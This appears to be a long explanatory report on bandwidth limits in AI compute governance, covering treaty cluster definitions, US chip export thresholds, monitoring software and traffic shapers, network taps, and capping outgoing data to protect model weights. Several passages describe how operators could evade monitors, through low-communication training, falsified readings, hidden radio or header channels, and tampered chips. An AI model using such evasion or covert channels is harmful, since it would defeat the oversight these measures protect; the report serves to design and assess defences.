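The comparison is rough, because the simulated training runs may not match a site of this size. It suggests that a cap high enough for a fully used site's text traffic would slow ordinary data-parallel training only about threefold and would not slow Decoupled DiLoCo. Real demand may be far lower than 60 Gb/s. DeepSeek's whole service received an average of 15 MB/s (0.12 Gb/s) in February 2025. A cap based on that level of use could be below what even Decoupled DiLoCo needs, but that cap would have to rise as the service grew.

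For these reasons, a site cap cannot replace caps around pods. It could add a second barrier, since data sent between chips at different sites would have to pass through both kinds of cap.

### Bandwidth in a draft treaty

Treaty drafters have also used bandwidth to decide which chips count as one cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the computing Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

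To check this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and bring large groups of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, a group of chips could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit requires a definition of a group, because otherwise an owner could call a large cluster several small ones.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the definition of a cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or if they are networked to work on something together. Owners may therefore exceed 25 Gb/s, but they must then count the connected chips as one cluster and register it if it is over the size limit.

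The drafters wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident but that would still prevent unmonitored clusters from jointly training a dangerous model. They chose 25 Gb/s because it is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. In Meta's training cluster, each chip had a 400 Gb/s connection. At 25 Gb/s, sending one full gradient for Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four minutes, while computing a training step takes about six seconds. The limit is therefore a reasonable dividing line for ordinary data-parallel training.

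The 25 Gb/s threshold is less suitable for newer training methods. The links in Google's four-region run were 5 to 12 times slower than that. Under the draft, chips joined by such links would still count as one cluster because they were working on the same task. But it is much easier for a verifier to inspect a fast cable than to establish what a group of chips was working on. As MIRI acknowledges, the draft already prohibited training across many small clusters, but an inspector who found one of them might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger run.

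### Small, undeclared clusters

Rahman (2026) examined this weakness for MIRI in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* In Rahman's computer simulation, a well-funded developer could train a large model over ordinary internet connections by using many clusters, each too small to need registration under the draft. The simulated runs exceeded every training-compute threshold Rahman considered, including the draft's 10^24 operations and the 10^26 in a Californian law.

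The result is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments. Rahman based the main estimates of lost efficiency on models with at most 16 billion weights, trained by at most 16 groups of chips. The simulated runs involve models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many groups. Rahman considers the general finding robust but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact figures, especially above 10^26 operations. Efficiency falls as the number of groups grows, so the largest runs would need far more hardware than the same training in one place.

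Rahman thinks bandwidth caps would do little against clusters of this kind. Internet providers have too many customers for anyone to audit them all, and cutting household connections to far below present speeds would be politically unacceptable. This criticism applies to public internet connections and to chips that the verifier has not found, but not directly to a declared data centre, where inspectors can check the cables and the devices attached to them.

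In response, MIRI added a memory threshold. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. The original draft counted only computing speed, although memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold during training. MIRI estimates that with this change a secret run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many clusters, which would make it harder to hide. The 25 Gb/s figure stays in the definition.

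MIRI relies mostly on measures unrelated to bandwidth for detection. The coalition would track down most existing chips at the start, protect whistleblowers, and allow the United States and China to demand inspections of suspicious sites. A large secret operation would need technicians to set up and maintain every cluster, and any of them might report it.

### The chip-to-chip threshold in US export law

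The United States has already used a bandwidth threshold in law, although it applied to the sale of chips and not to the networks around them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the requirement covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

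- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, adding both directions together and leaving out traffic with ordinary working memory.
- Its processing performance was at least 4,800.

BIS calculated processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would score 4,800.

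A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing the chip's links without reducing its computing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip links | Licence needed under the 2022 test | Licence needed under the 2023 test |
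|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

A year later BIS concluded that the threshold had left out chips that mattered. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new test for the most powerful chips no longer mentions the speed of their links. It covers any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800. It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density, which relates performance to the area of the chip, is 5.92 or more. BIS added density so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. (In its reply to one commenter, the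 same document states that BIS kept the transfer-rate condition, which conflicts with its description of the new test.)

As the history shows, if a rule applies only when two conditions are both met, and bandwidth is one of them, a seller can escape the rule by changing whichever is cheaper to change. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because slower links do not exempt chips that are in the same place or work on the same task.

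### What DeepSeek's training on H800s shows

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The main stage took less than two months, and by Rahman's figures training used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a twelfth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek adapted the model and its software to the slower links. For example, it limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the work so that the chips computed while data was in transit.

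This is good evidence that cutting chip-to-chip link speeds by about half does not prevent developers from training a strong model. It also shows that developers will redesign their models around a slow connection, so estimates based on existing designs may overstate the effect of a limit.

DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about the caps proposed for pods, which are far stricter. An H800 can still send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server. That is 1,600 times what Lucid would let a whole rack of 72 chips send, and 1.6 million times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod of 128. The reduction also applied only to the links inside each server. Every H800 in DeepSeek's cluster still had a 400 Gb/s connection to other servers, as fast as those in Meta's cluster. A pod cap would instead leave the links inside a server alone and restrict outside connections of the kind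 DeepSeek relied on heavily.

DeepSeek's run did not test very slow connections between groups, or groups too small to hold the model. Runs over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, are a better guide to very slow connections.

US policy has moved further away from link speeds. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around its chip export limits by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restricts who may use chips remotely. It requires a licence to supply data centres that provide companies headquartered in China and certain other places with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites.

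## Devices that enforce a cap, and how far they can be trusted

A bandwidth cap around a pod has to hold every day in a building that the operator controls, whereas export officials can check a chip's specifications once, before the sale. Published methods of enforcing a cap range from software on the operator's own servers to limits built into the chips. The stronger methods generally take longer to prepare but require less trust from the verifier.

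### Monitoring software

Software can measure traffic without restricting it. In MIRI's version, the verifier supplies a small program that the operator installs on every server. The program reads the network cards' existing counts of data sent and received, and sends them to a central database. An alarm goes off when traffic between two servers exceeds the agreed level, and the verifier can follow the figures on a live dashboard or in periodic reports. MIRI estimates that this takes a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new hardware, so a company could adopt it before any law or treaty required it.

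The verifier has to believe that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. In the simplest arrangement, the verifier has only the operator's assurance of this. In a stronger one, a security chip or a protected part of the processor would sign the figures, so that the verifier could detect later changes.

Chip makers' management software already gives operators detailed information about how their clusters are connected. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think this software may be the easiest solution when the operator is cooperative, but they are unsure whether a government could require it without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it. Data centres also combine equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, so one program may not work everywhere.

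### MIRI's trial on four chips

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested the monitoring software for MIRI and published the results in July 2026. They used two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two A100 chips and 160 GB of chip memory. Each server acted as a tiny pod, and the 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link between them acted as the pod boundary. Inside each server, the chips exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in servers built for training.

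Sarbakysh and Moskvin first tested the software on two ordinary training runs, which it was supposed to catch. One run used Llama 3.1 8B, and the other used a Mixtral mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. In both runs each chip stored only a share of the weights, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients at every step. They then ran models that produce text, images and video to see whether permitted work would set off false alarms.

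| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |

In the trial, ordinary training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as text inference. The difference was so clear partly because every model fitted on one or two chips, so inference could run inside a single server and only requests and results crossed the link. A pod of the right size would also limit inference traffic on the link to requests and results, but the trial did not test large inference systems that spread one model over many servers.

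The last test imitated an operator trying to hide a training run. Using DiLoCo, each server trained Llama 3.1 8B alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the model kept learning. The link was silent most of the time, but the bursts were still at least 150 times the alert level of 1 MB/s, and the software detected the run. The second alert, for more than 2 GB in an hour, gives some protection against slower transfers too, since one exchange for this model is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight.

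The trial suggests that such a run is harder to block than to detect. MIRI also proposes 1 MB/s as a hard limit, and at that speed the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send. The ordinary training run sent 10 TB at around 2 GB/s, so it must have lasted about an hour and a half. If the DiLoCo run took about as long, the hard limit would have slowed it by a factor of about 20, and the ordinary run by a factor of about 2,000. MIRI's example of a prohibitive slowdown is a factor of 100.

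Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the software as trivial to deceive, because the operator controls the machines that measure and report the traffic. An average developer could hide a violation, and a state could do so more easily. The program also took readings only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, although the hourly total would still include them. It monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each server. A complete version would have to cover every network card and the separate networks that staff use to manage the machines. A hard limit would avoid the problem of slow readings because it restricts the data directly.

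They also call their DiLoCo test a naive attempt at evasion. They did not try methods that send even less data, such as Streaming DiLoCo or SWARM. They also did not test the experiments that take up much of AI companies' computing, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. Either could produce traffic unlike that of ordinary training or inference. They want future work to first repeat the tests on more realistic hardware, and then make serious attempts to defeat the system.

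### Unplugged cables and switchable equipment

A verifier can learn more from the wiring than from the operator's software, because anyone in the room can inspect the wiring. The simplest physical measure is to disconnect the fast cables between pods. Scher and Thiergart think this would work but may not be a good long-term solution, because staff would have to reconnect the cables whenever they wanted to load a new model at full speed.

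To enforce a strict cap, the operator needs equipment that slows the link down. Replacing fast cables with ordinary ones would not be enough, because even a standard Ethernet cable can carry at least 1,000 times as much data as Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow.

The switch that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models, which has slow and fast settings, would do this. Inspectors would check its position and make random visits to look for changed connections. The verifier would also have to monitor the supply chain, since someone could modify a cable or switch sold as slow so that it ran faster.

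In November 2024 they rated the approach highly feasible and estimated it could be ready in less than two years. Manufacturers could probably adapt existing technology with small changes. They considered the inspections straightforward. Ruling out secret communication devices was the harder security problem, but they expected it to be solvable.

### Throttling devices at each pod

Lucid Computing would install a separate device, called a traffic shaper, where each pod connects to the rest of the network. The shaper holds back data that would exceed the cap, averaged over a minute in the recommended setting. It only has to count data, so the traffic can stay encrypted. Network engineers already use such equipment. Lucid describes the whole design as rapidly deployable but gives no date.

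The verifier and the operator may each distrust a device the other made. Lucid suggests installing one from each party in series, so that all traffic passes through both. The slower device sets the speed, so the verifier can rely on its own device. Alternatively, the two sides could develop a device together, perhaps with an independent mediator, using open designs and parts from several suppliers.

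Any device on a pod's only connection can also break. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 chips can earn about $100,000 a day by generating text. Any equipment on its link to customers therefore has to be at least as reliable as the network around it, and operators may want spares ready to take over.

Another approach puts the limiter closer to the chips. According to MIRI, the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays, the units that slide into a rack. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle network traffic. MIRI sees it as further evidence that bandwidth limits are practical.

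### Limits built into chips

The "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed at RAND would have the chips themselves enforce the limit. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips come assembled into a pod, and each can connect at high speed only to the others in that pod. Connections to anything else are severely limited. A protected hardware component, called a root of trust, confirms that the pod is intact. The chips stop working if they detect altered internal software or an added chip.

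O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that limits how many other chips each chip can connect to, without fixing in advance which ones. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A trusted body, such as a regulator, could raise or lower the cap depending on what the owner is allowed to do.

One difficulty is that no single part of a cluster has information about the whole. A network card or switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send each other, so that whoever issues the keys would decide which chips can work together. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to and from its server's main processor, but the fast links between chips would probably need additional encryption hardware.

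Repairs are another problem because chips in large clusters fail regularly. A fixed set of chips would need a secure way to admit replacements, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question. They also ask whether anyone could adjust a built-in limit remotely without letting attackers do the same. Without such adjustments, a limit chosen when the chip was made might be too loose for later training methods or too tight for later inference.

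These limits would take the longest to introduce. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the chips in use. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* already lists selling chips in fixed sets as one possible way to enforce American export rules.

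Built-in limits also require the most trust in the manufacturer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, avoids them for this reason. It treats any processor that a party did not make in its own country as untrusted, even after inspection. It also calls for equipment that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new chips.

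### Network taps

A bandwidth limiter restricts how much data passes, whereas a network tap records what the data was. The tap copies the traffic and computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with different data. The verifier receives the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

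A tap can reveal violations that a cap cannot detect. A reinforcement learning run that consists mostly of inference may stay under a cap, but its prompts and answers would not match the declared work. However, a tap needs a much larger system around it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, and describes this as possible within a few years with serious effort. A tap is also harder to use with encrypted traffic, because the operator eventually has to supply the keys.

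Recording traffic takes far more processing than limiting it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a 400 Gb/s link. With 9,000-byte packets, which are common for large transfers, such a link carries about 5.5 million packets per second, and a 16-byte hash for each produces 88 MB/s of records. A 32-core server processor kept up with the large packets, but not with the smallest ones. On a DPU, the kind of processor Amodo used for its bandwidth limiter, hashing reached at most about 162 Gb/s. Placing a full server on every link would take up a lot of space, and many links in new data centres are already two to four times faster than the one tested.

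The task is much easier at the edge of the data centre, where there is less traffic. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips generate about 385,000 tokens per second, or 96 MB/s at 250 bytes per token, most of which is formatting. Taps that could handle 100 times the expected external traffic of 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that a data centre of this size cost to build. Inside the building, Cankaya estimates the share at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for the network that connects chips to storage, and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent for the network between groups of chips. Traffic between chips is so heavy that the taps would record only random samples.

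The fastest links, between chips in the same rack, are the hardest to tap because they often use copper wires. A simple splitter can divert some of the light from an optical fibre, but copying signals from copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture the equipment would take at least a year. Taps between racks would miss any traffic that stays on the copper links.

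Google can closely link more than 9,000 of its AI chips into one group, within which they communicate without using the network between groups. Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place within one such group without sending traffic through a tap outside it. A cap at the group's boundary would not slow that run either.

Taps have long been used in finance, where regulators need complete records from traders who may try to hide what they do. The German stock exchange uses dozens of them. Under an AI agreement, the operator would also fear that the verifier's device could spy on it. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre to show the operator every bit that the verifier receives. The operator can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the device sends nothing else, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

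The 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid proposes would also make it far easier for a tap to record all the traffic on a pod's link, because the link would carry at most 1/400 of the traffic in Amodo's tests.

### Hidden links and tampered equipment

A traffic shaper enforces the limit outside the operator's software, so the operator cannot evade it simply by reporting false figures. But the shaper restricts only the cables that run through it, so data could still leave the pod by another route, such as an undeclared network card, an uncapped management network, or a radio transmitter. Even the speed of a 5G phone could be enough for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest placing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

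Inspectors can also look for undeclared network parts. Lucid wants them to open every AI server at least once, before it enters service. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes adding sensors that listen for suspicious radio or sound signals. These would send the verifier only an alarm, to protect the operator's secrets. Both sides would check from time to time that the sensors worked as agreed.

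Data can also travel hidden inside permitted traffic, for example in the timing of messages or unused parts of their headers. This is a serious problem for taps, which are supposed to account for all communication, but a much smaller one for caps. Cankaya's rough estimate, which needs testing, is that 100 bits per second could get past taps at the site's edge even with countermeasures. At that speed, the 8.12 GB exchange in Scher and Thiergart's example would take about 20 years. A hidden channel that helped with training would have to be far faster, so it would probably need a physical cable or transmitter that inspectors could find.

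The limiting device may be faulty by design, or someone may alter it after installation. Published proposals combine precautions against this, including supply-chain checks, cameras, locked enclosures, random inspections and devices from both parties. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not rely on tamper-evident seals alone, because it considers complete protection against a highly capable state unlikely in the near future without guards or cameras. It proposes recording everyone who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Because guards and inspectors might be bribed or recruited, it suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

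O'Gara and colleagues note a further weakness of limits built into chips, which is that a few compromised devices could connect pods that should be separate. An attacker might therefore need to defeat only a few chips, which would make a difficult and expensive method of tampering much more affordable.

No protection has to be perfect if the operator wants to remain in the agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* puts the condition for deterring a secret violation as follows:

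chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

An operator could practise on copies of the equipment, but in the real data centre it would have to get past every layer of protection each time. But even a high chance of detection may not deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from a new model, or only mild penalties for cheating.

Equipment faults make penalties harder to apply, because a broken sensor and a deliberate violation can look the same. The draft therefore proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm and settle its cause. A hard cap should produce fewer disputes than monitoring software, because it only delays excess data, whereas an alert forces the parties to decide whether someone broke the rules.

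So far the case for these protections rests on expert judgement. MIRI's trial barely addressed security, and Lucid leaves a complete analysis of physical security to later work.

### What operators would have to change

According to Lucid, the heaviest burden on developers is that each pod must become a "pure inference appliance", which exchanges only requests and answers with the outside. Many current systems don't work this way. For example, an agent that writes software may run its code on the same machines as the model, read files directly from the company's storage, and download whatever programs it needs.

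Lucid would move such tools outside the pod, so each tool call would cross the capped link twice and pass through the random router. Ordinary processors can run these tools, since running a test or opening a web page rarely needs an AI chip.

Lucid expects this to cause little difficulty for generating text, classifying documents or ranking search results, especially at companies that already use standard software to serve models. It expects much more disruption for engineers who debug interactively on the machine, install software as they go, or write their own low-level code, though many of these activities could move to machines outside the pod. Its early analysis suggests that serving models would need only modest changes, but Lucid has not studied the full effect on developers.

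A cap would probably hinder research more than service to customers. MIRI notes that experiments account for a significant share of chip use, and experiments often need the flexibility that an inference-only pod lacks. An agreement that put every chip behind a cap would therefore restrict much more than the large training runs it was meant to stop. The parties could exempt some chips, but would then need another way to check what those chips were doing.

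The equipment is unlikely to be the main expense. Scher and Thiergart expect low development costs but warn that extra physical security could be expensive. Inspectors need salaries, a badly chosen cap would slow inference, and operators would lose business if image generation were banned. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects verification as a whole to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

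### How easily a state could remove the caps

Caps on network equipment are easy to reverse, which Scher and Thiergart count as both a strength and a weakness. If large training runs became safe, operators could switch the fast links back on and keep using the same chips. The parties could also adjust the caps as training methods changed. Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if they can leave it with their expensive hardware intact.

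A government could just as easily restore the links because its priorities had changed. Scher and Thiergart compare this with the American withdrawal from the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. A state that leaves an agreement openly can send the inspectors home and reconnect the cables without having to get around the cameras or enclosures.

The other parties would still have some warning, because inspectors would either notice the change or be expelled, which would itself be a signal. A large training run takes months even on fast links, but that time would help them only if they had already decided how to respond.

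Scher and Thiergart think restrictions that must last decades would need limits more permanent than network equipment allows. A fixed set is harder to undo, because the owner would have to defeat the protections in the chips or replace the chips. But over decades, a determined state could build its own chips without limits.

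## Limiting outgoing data to protect model weights

A company that limits outgoing data to protect its own weights has no reason to remove the limit, unlike a state that wants to leave a treaty. Its limit has to withstand intruders instead, including any who have taken over every server in the building. It can do this because it restricts only the quantity of data:

most an intruder can take = limit per day × days until someone stops the transfer

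*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) gives the example of a single cable that carries at most 100 GB a day. That limit holds whatever software the chips are running. The defender does not have to recognise the weights among the outgoing data, or even know about the break-in. But the device that sets the limit must be out of the intruder's reach, and the data must have no other way out.

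The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make stealing them take days or weeks. Without the limit, the theft would be over before anyone could react. The delay gives the defender time to find the intruder and cut the connection. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if the theft took two years, newer models would have made the stolen one much less valuable. Most other secrets, such as a company's source code or a dissident's emails, are too small to protect this way because they would pass through in moments.

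### Greenblatt's estimate of a model's lifetime output

In the 2024 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether a limit could prevent the theft altogether. If all the answers a model ever sends to its users take up less space than its weights, the developer could cap total outgoing data at the size of those answers. No intruder could then get a complete copy of the weights out over the network, however long the break-in lasted.

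According to the Chinchilla scaling rule of thumb, developers get the most from their computing power by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt expects that a company's best model will process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. If demand were higher, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger model.

The top of this range is 2,000 tokens per weight, so the scaling argument alone is not enough to show that the two quantities are comparable. But most of these tokens are prompts, which the data centre receives and does not have to send back, and the operator can compress the answers. Greenblatt concludes that a top model's total output will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and could be smaller.

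A rough calculation for a future GPT-6 illustrates this. Greenblatt assumes that GPT-4's weights take up 10^12 bytes (1 TB) when compressed, and that each new generation has ten times as many weights. GPT-6 would then take up 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB. As an example of an enormous amount of text, the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth:

8 × 10^9 people × 10^5 tokens = 8 × 10^14 tokens

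If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, all these books would take up 10^13 bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Greenblatt later added a check based on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words and output grew tenfold with each model generation, GPT-6 would produce about 2 × 10^14 tokens in six months.

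Models have since grown more slowly than this calculation assumed, while their output has grown quickly. Lucid Computing's example of a current frontier model, at 12 TB, is about an eighth of the size assumed for GPT-6. A commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues notes that Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025, and guesses that a tenth of them were output. At that rate, Google's models would write a book for everyone on earth in eight months. That total covers many models, so it does not refute the argument about a company's best model, but both trends make the ratio of model size to output less favourable for limiting outgoing data.

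Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of ensuring, relatively cheaply, that attackers could not get the weights out without defeating the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt thought it about 60 per cent likely that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. These are guesses by someone who is not a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours on the question, and had not asked experts to review the post. AI companies could make better estimates, because they know how much text each of their models produces.

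### Why the limit cannot be very low

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for all the output meant for customers. Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, and they assume a frontier model is 1 TB in size. A limit just high enough to serve customers would therefore delay the theft of the weights by only about a day.

Their estimate of the traffic contains an arithmetic error. It is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, not the 500 GB they give. They then assume that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, which should give 4 TB a day. If only a tenth of tokens are output, as the commenter guesses, the result is 0.8 TB, close to the original figure. The commenter estimates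 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. Rinberg largely agrees with it.

Demand also varies over the day, so a fixed limit has to be well above the average. Rinberg suggests allowing short bursts but strictly capping the total over a longer period, such as a day. A company with several data centres has to consider their limits together, because an intruder who controlled more than one could take a different part of the weights from each.

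However, an intruder probably cannot use the whole allowance. If stolen data took up all the outgoing capacity, customers would stop getting answers and the company would notice. Greenblatt thinks it would also be hard to generate large amounts of fake traffic for a long time, or to hide much data in real answers without making them noticeably worse. An intruder who can safely use only a tenth of the allowance needs ten times as long to steal the weights, so a limit can be useful even if the total it allows is several times the size of the weights.

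### Compressing answers before they leave

The defender can lower the limit without cutting customers off by making the answers smaller. Greenblatt's method uses a second, weaker model to predict what the strong model will write. The sender then has to transmit only the information that the prediction lacks. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, comes very close to this cost for each token:

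bits needed = −log2(probability the weaker model gave to the token)

A token takes about 0.015 bits to encode if the weaker model assigned it a probability of 99 per cent, one bit if the probability was 50 per cent, and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand.

Greenblatt divides the site into an inner data centre, which holds the strong model, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model, chosen so that its theft would do little harm. The outer data centre numbers each request and passes it to the inner one. The strong model writes the answer, and the inner data centre compresses it using the weaker model's predictions. The outer data centre uses its own copy to make the same predictions and reconstruct the answer exactly. The developer could also train the strong model to write short answers that the weaker one can easily predict.

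At this level of compression, ordinary message headers would take up far more space than the text. Customers like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which requires many small messages. Greenblatt suggests putting ten tokens from each of 128 answers into one message. At 0.1 bits per token, the text would take up 128 bits, plus 8 or 16 bits to identify the batch. The operator would need its own network protocol for this, because the headers in standard protocols are too large.

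Fabien Roger tested the basic idea for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of small open models. Roger trained a larger model to answer instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers from the larger one. The answers could be compressed to less than one bit per token, compared with 17 bits for an uncompressed token number. However, the larger model always chose its most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict than the more varied answers many services give. Compression improved as the two models grew in proportion, but Greenblatt still thought that 0.1 bits, the figure in the GPT-6 calculation, was unlikely without further measures.

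Rinberg's team, which included two researchers from Anthropic, later tested several methods on larger models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the compressed size as a fraction of the original.

| Method | Tested on | Compressed size | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | Most text | 0.33 | The exact answer |
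| Predictions by Mistral 7B, a small open model | Chatbot conversations | 0.18 | The exact answer |
| The same model with LoRA additions for each subject | Chatbot conversations | 0.09 | The exact answer |
| A short rewrite, then compression | Mathematics and code | 0.034–0.039 | A shorter answer |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006–0.004 | The weaker model's answer, sometimes corrected |

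The LoRA additions, trained on particular subjects, made the exact method twice as effective. Most of the benefit remained when a program chose the addition from the prompt alone. Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced the size further, without lowering accuracy in the tests. An exact method would extend the one-day delay to about five days, or ten with the LoRA additions, and rewriting would extend it to about 20.

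The yes-or-no method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its own solution. The large model, Claude Opus, answers yes or no, and Haiku revises its work. Because the inner data centre can run an identical copy of Haiku and generate the same questions, only the ten answers have to leave the data centre, at one bit each. Sending a typical Opus solution to a competition mathematics problem would take about 18,000 bits.

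The gain in quality varies widely between tests. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, the method corrected 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The 72 per cent comes from a set of only 12 problems. Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions, to see how much it improved without help. On a programming test it then corrected 36 per cent of these problems, compared with 38 per cent when Opus answered. The difference was larger in geometry, where Haiku corrected 28 per cent alone and 37 per cent with Opus. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the small model checking its own work, which requires nothing from the large one. Rinberg writes in a post that the method is not ready for real use, and the post's estimate of 250 days to steal a model assumes that the method works every time.

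Measured results can replace the 0.1 bits in Greenblatt's calculation. If the ratios for exact compression refer to plain text at about four bytes per token, then a ratio of 0.09 means nearly three bits per token, and a short rewrite takes a little over one bit per token of the original answer. The last column below applies the same calculation to DeepSeek, whose models wrote 168 billion tokens a day in February 2025. At that rate, they would write 30 trillion tokens in six months. Each model takes up 1.34 TB at 16 bits per weight.

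| Bits per token | Source of the figure | GPT-6 calculation: output ÷ weights | DeepSeek, six months: output ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No compression | 17 | 48 |
| 3 | Exact compression with LoRA additions | 3 | 8.5 |
| 1 | Roughly Roger's test, or a short rewrite | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | Greenblatt's optimistic case | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Total outgoing data stays clearly below the size of the weights only in the optimistic case, so the compression measured so far supports treating the limit as a useful line of defence, but not as an absolute guarantee. At one bit per token, an intruder at DeepSeek would have needed to use over a third of all outgoing text for six months to steal the weights. These figures are for text, and a service that generates images or video would need a much higher limit.

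### Keeping more of the work inside

A developer can also keep some of the model's output in the data centre. If the model writes several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave. Customers usually don't need to see the model's intermediate reasoning, so that can stay too. Greenblatt would store the unsent output inside and have another AI system check it, so that staff could still look at anything suspicious.

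The company's own researchers may use the model more heavily than any customer. Greenblatt suggests giving them computers next to the data centre, with a second limit between those computers and the outside world. Much of their data would never need to leave the local network.

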